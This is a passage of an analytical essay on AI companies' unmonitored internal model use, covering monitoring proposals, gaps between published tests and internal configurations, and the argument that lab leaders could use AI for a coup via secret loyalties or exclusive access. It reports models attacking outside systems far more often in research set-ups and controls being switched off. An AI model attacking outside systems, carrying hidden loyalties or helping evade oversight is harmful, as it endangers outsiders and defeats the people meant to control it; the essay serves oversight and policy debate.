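Anthropic has since corrected its February risk report, which hadn't considered the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low. It also thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had believed. Zvi has the same worry, and points out that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a huge number of people before anyone notices.

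### Should labs monitor all internal use?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that AI companies should monitor their internal use of AI. He thinks an AI company is more like a laboratory working on pathogens than a car maker testing a prototype on its own grounds, because what it is testing could get out and endanger outsiders. Companies use unreleased models to write security code, including code that helps keep those same models contained.

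At a minimum, Adler wants companies to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming or other bad behaviour, and follow up on what they find. He expects they will soon also need controls that can intervene while a model is working. He advises outsiders to assume that a company can't see all of its internal use unless it specifically says otherwise.

OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose substantial monitoring of their coding agents, so that assumption is too pessimistic for some of their work. But the events of 2026 support Adler's list, because each item on it failed in at least one case. Anthropic's contractor traffic bypassed the logging that fed its reviews. Anthropic also kept transcripts of its hacking tests but analysed only a sample. OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents and let the test continue.

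Adler's minimum is offline monitoring, so it would take researchers very little time and would work for people who need their filters off. But monitoring can't undo a dangerous answer, so a lab still needs to block requests by default on the few subjects where one answer could do great harm.

### Do published tests describe what staff use?

At a briefing that Gioino reported on, Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the labs may not have gone through much safety testing, and that the tests labs publish before a release may not represent how the labs have been using the model. Chan called switched-off hacking safeguards "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents but didn't say which ones.

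OpenAI's own figures partly support Chan's argument. If its models attack outside systems over 100 times more often in a research set-up than in the customers' version, testing the customers' version reveals very little about the risk to OpenAI's own networks. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not led it to expect misbehaviour as severe as it later found.

This argument is weaker for dangerous abilities, because labs often test those with the safeguards off, and the results may describe an internal model better than a customer's. The Hugging Face comparison also involves an unusual hacking test with some impossible tasks, so the gap for ordinary coding is probably smaller. A lab could measure that gap by running the same behaviour tests on each configuration its staff use, and publish the results side by side. This would take testers' time but wouldn't delay anyone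 else.

Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". If Chan is right, Anthropic's contractor review also calls for caution, since a model did nearly all the reading.

### When the exempt person runs the company

Most internal controls are designed to guard against a junior employee, an outsider with a stolen account or the model itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a lab's leaders could be a danger too. People who seized power in the past needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do the same work, a small group could seize power without that help.

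Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law or the institution. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that persists when others, such as an army, adopt the system. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to abilities nobody else can match, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning.

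Exemptions matter most for the risk of exclusive access. A chief executive with unlogged access to an advanced helpful-only model would have a capable assistant that never refused a request. Any limit that didn't apply to the company's leaders would therefore miss the people best placed to misuse the model.

No one is known to have tried this, and today's models probably couldn't replace enough people to make it work. The argument is about much more capable systems, and people can reasonably disagree about how soon those will exist. But labs expect to use such systems internally first, and it would be difficult to impose limits on leaders who already had that technology. Anthropic accepts part of the argument, since it recommends that developers be able to stop even their chief executive from bypassing an internal usage policy.

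Limits on leaders would also barely slow research. A chief executive has no obvious need for an unlogged helpful-only model, and a researcher who does need one can work under supervision.

Customer-facing safeguards would do little here, though. A filter on biology questions wouldn't stop a leader who wanted help with blackmail or a takeover of government computer systems, and engineers can train refusals out of a model if their boss tells them to. More generally, insiders run these controls and can switch them off. At Anthropic, one setting unintentionally switched them off for eleven months.

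That objection is strong against any control that one person can disable, but weaker if several people have to agree. A lab could require two departments to approve turning off logging, alert its board automatically whenever somebody does so, and keep a copy of the logs where executives can't delete it. None of this would slow down an ordinary request. If the alert went out whenever logging was off, even by accident, it would also catch mistakes like the contractor setting.

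A chief executive who appoints everyone involved could still pressure them. Some people with access to the logs therefore need to be outside the company, and the lab's leaders shouldn't be able to dismiss them. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents is a step in this direction, but it is temporary, covers only particular events, and required Anthropic's agreement.
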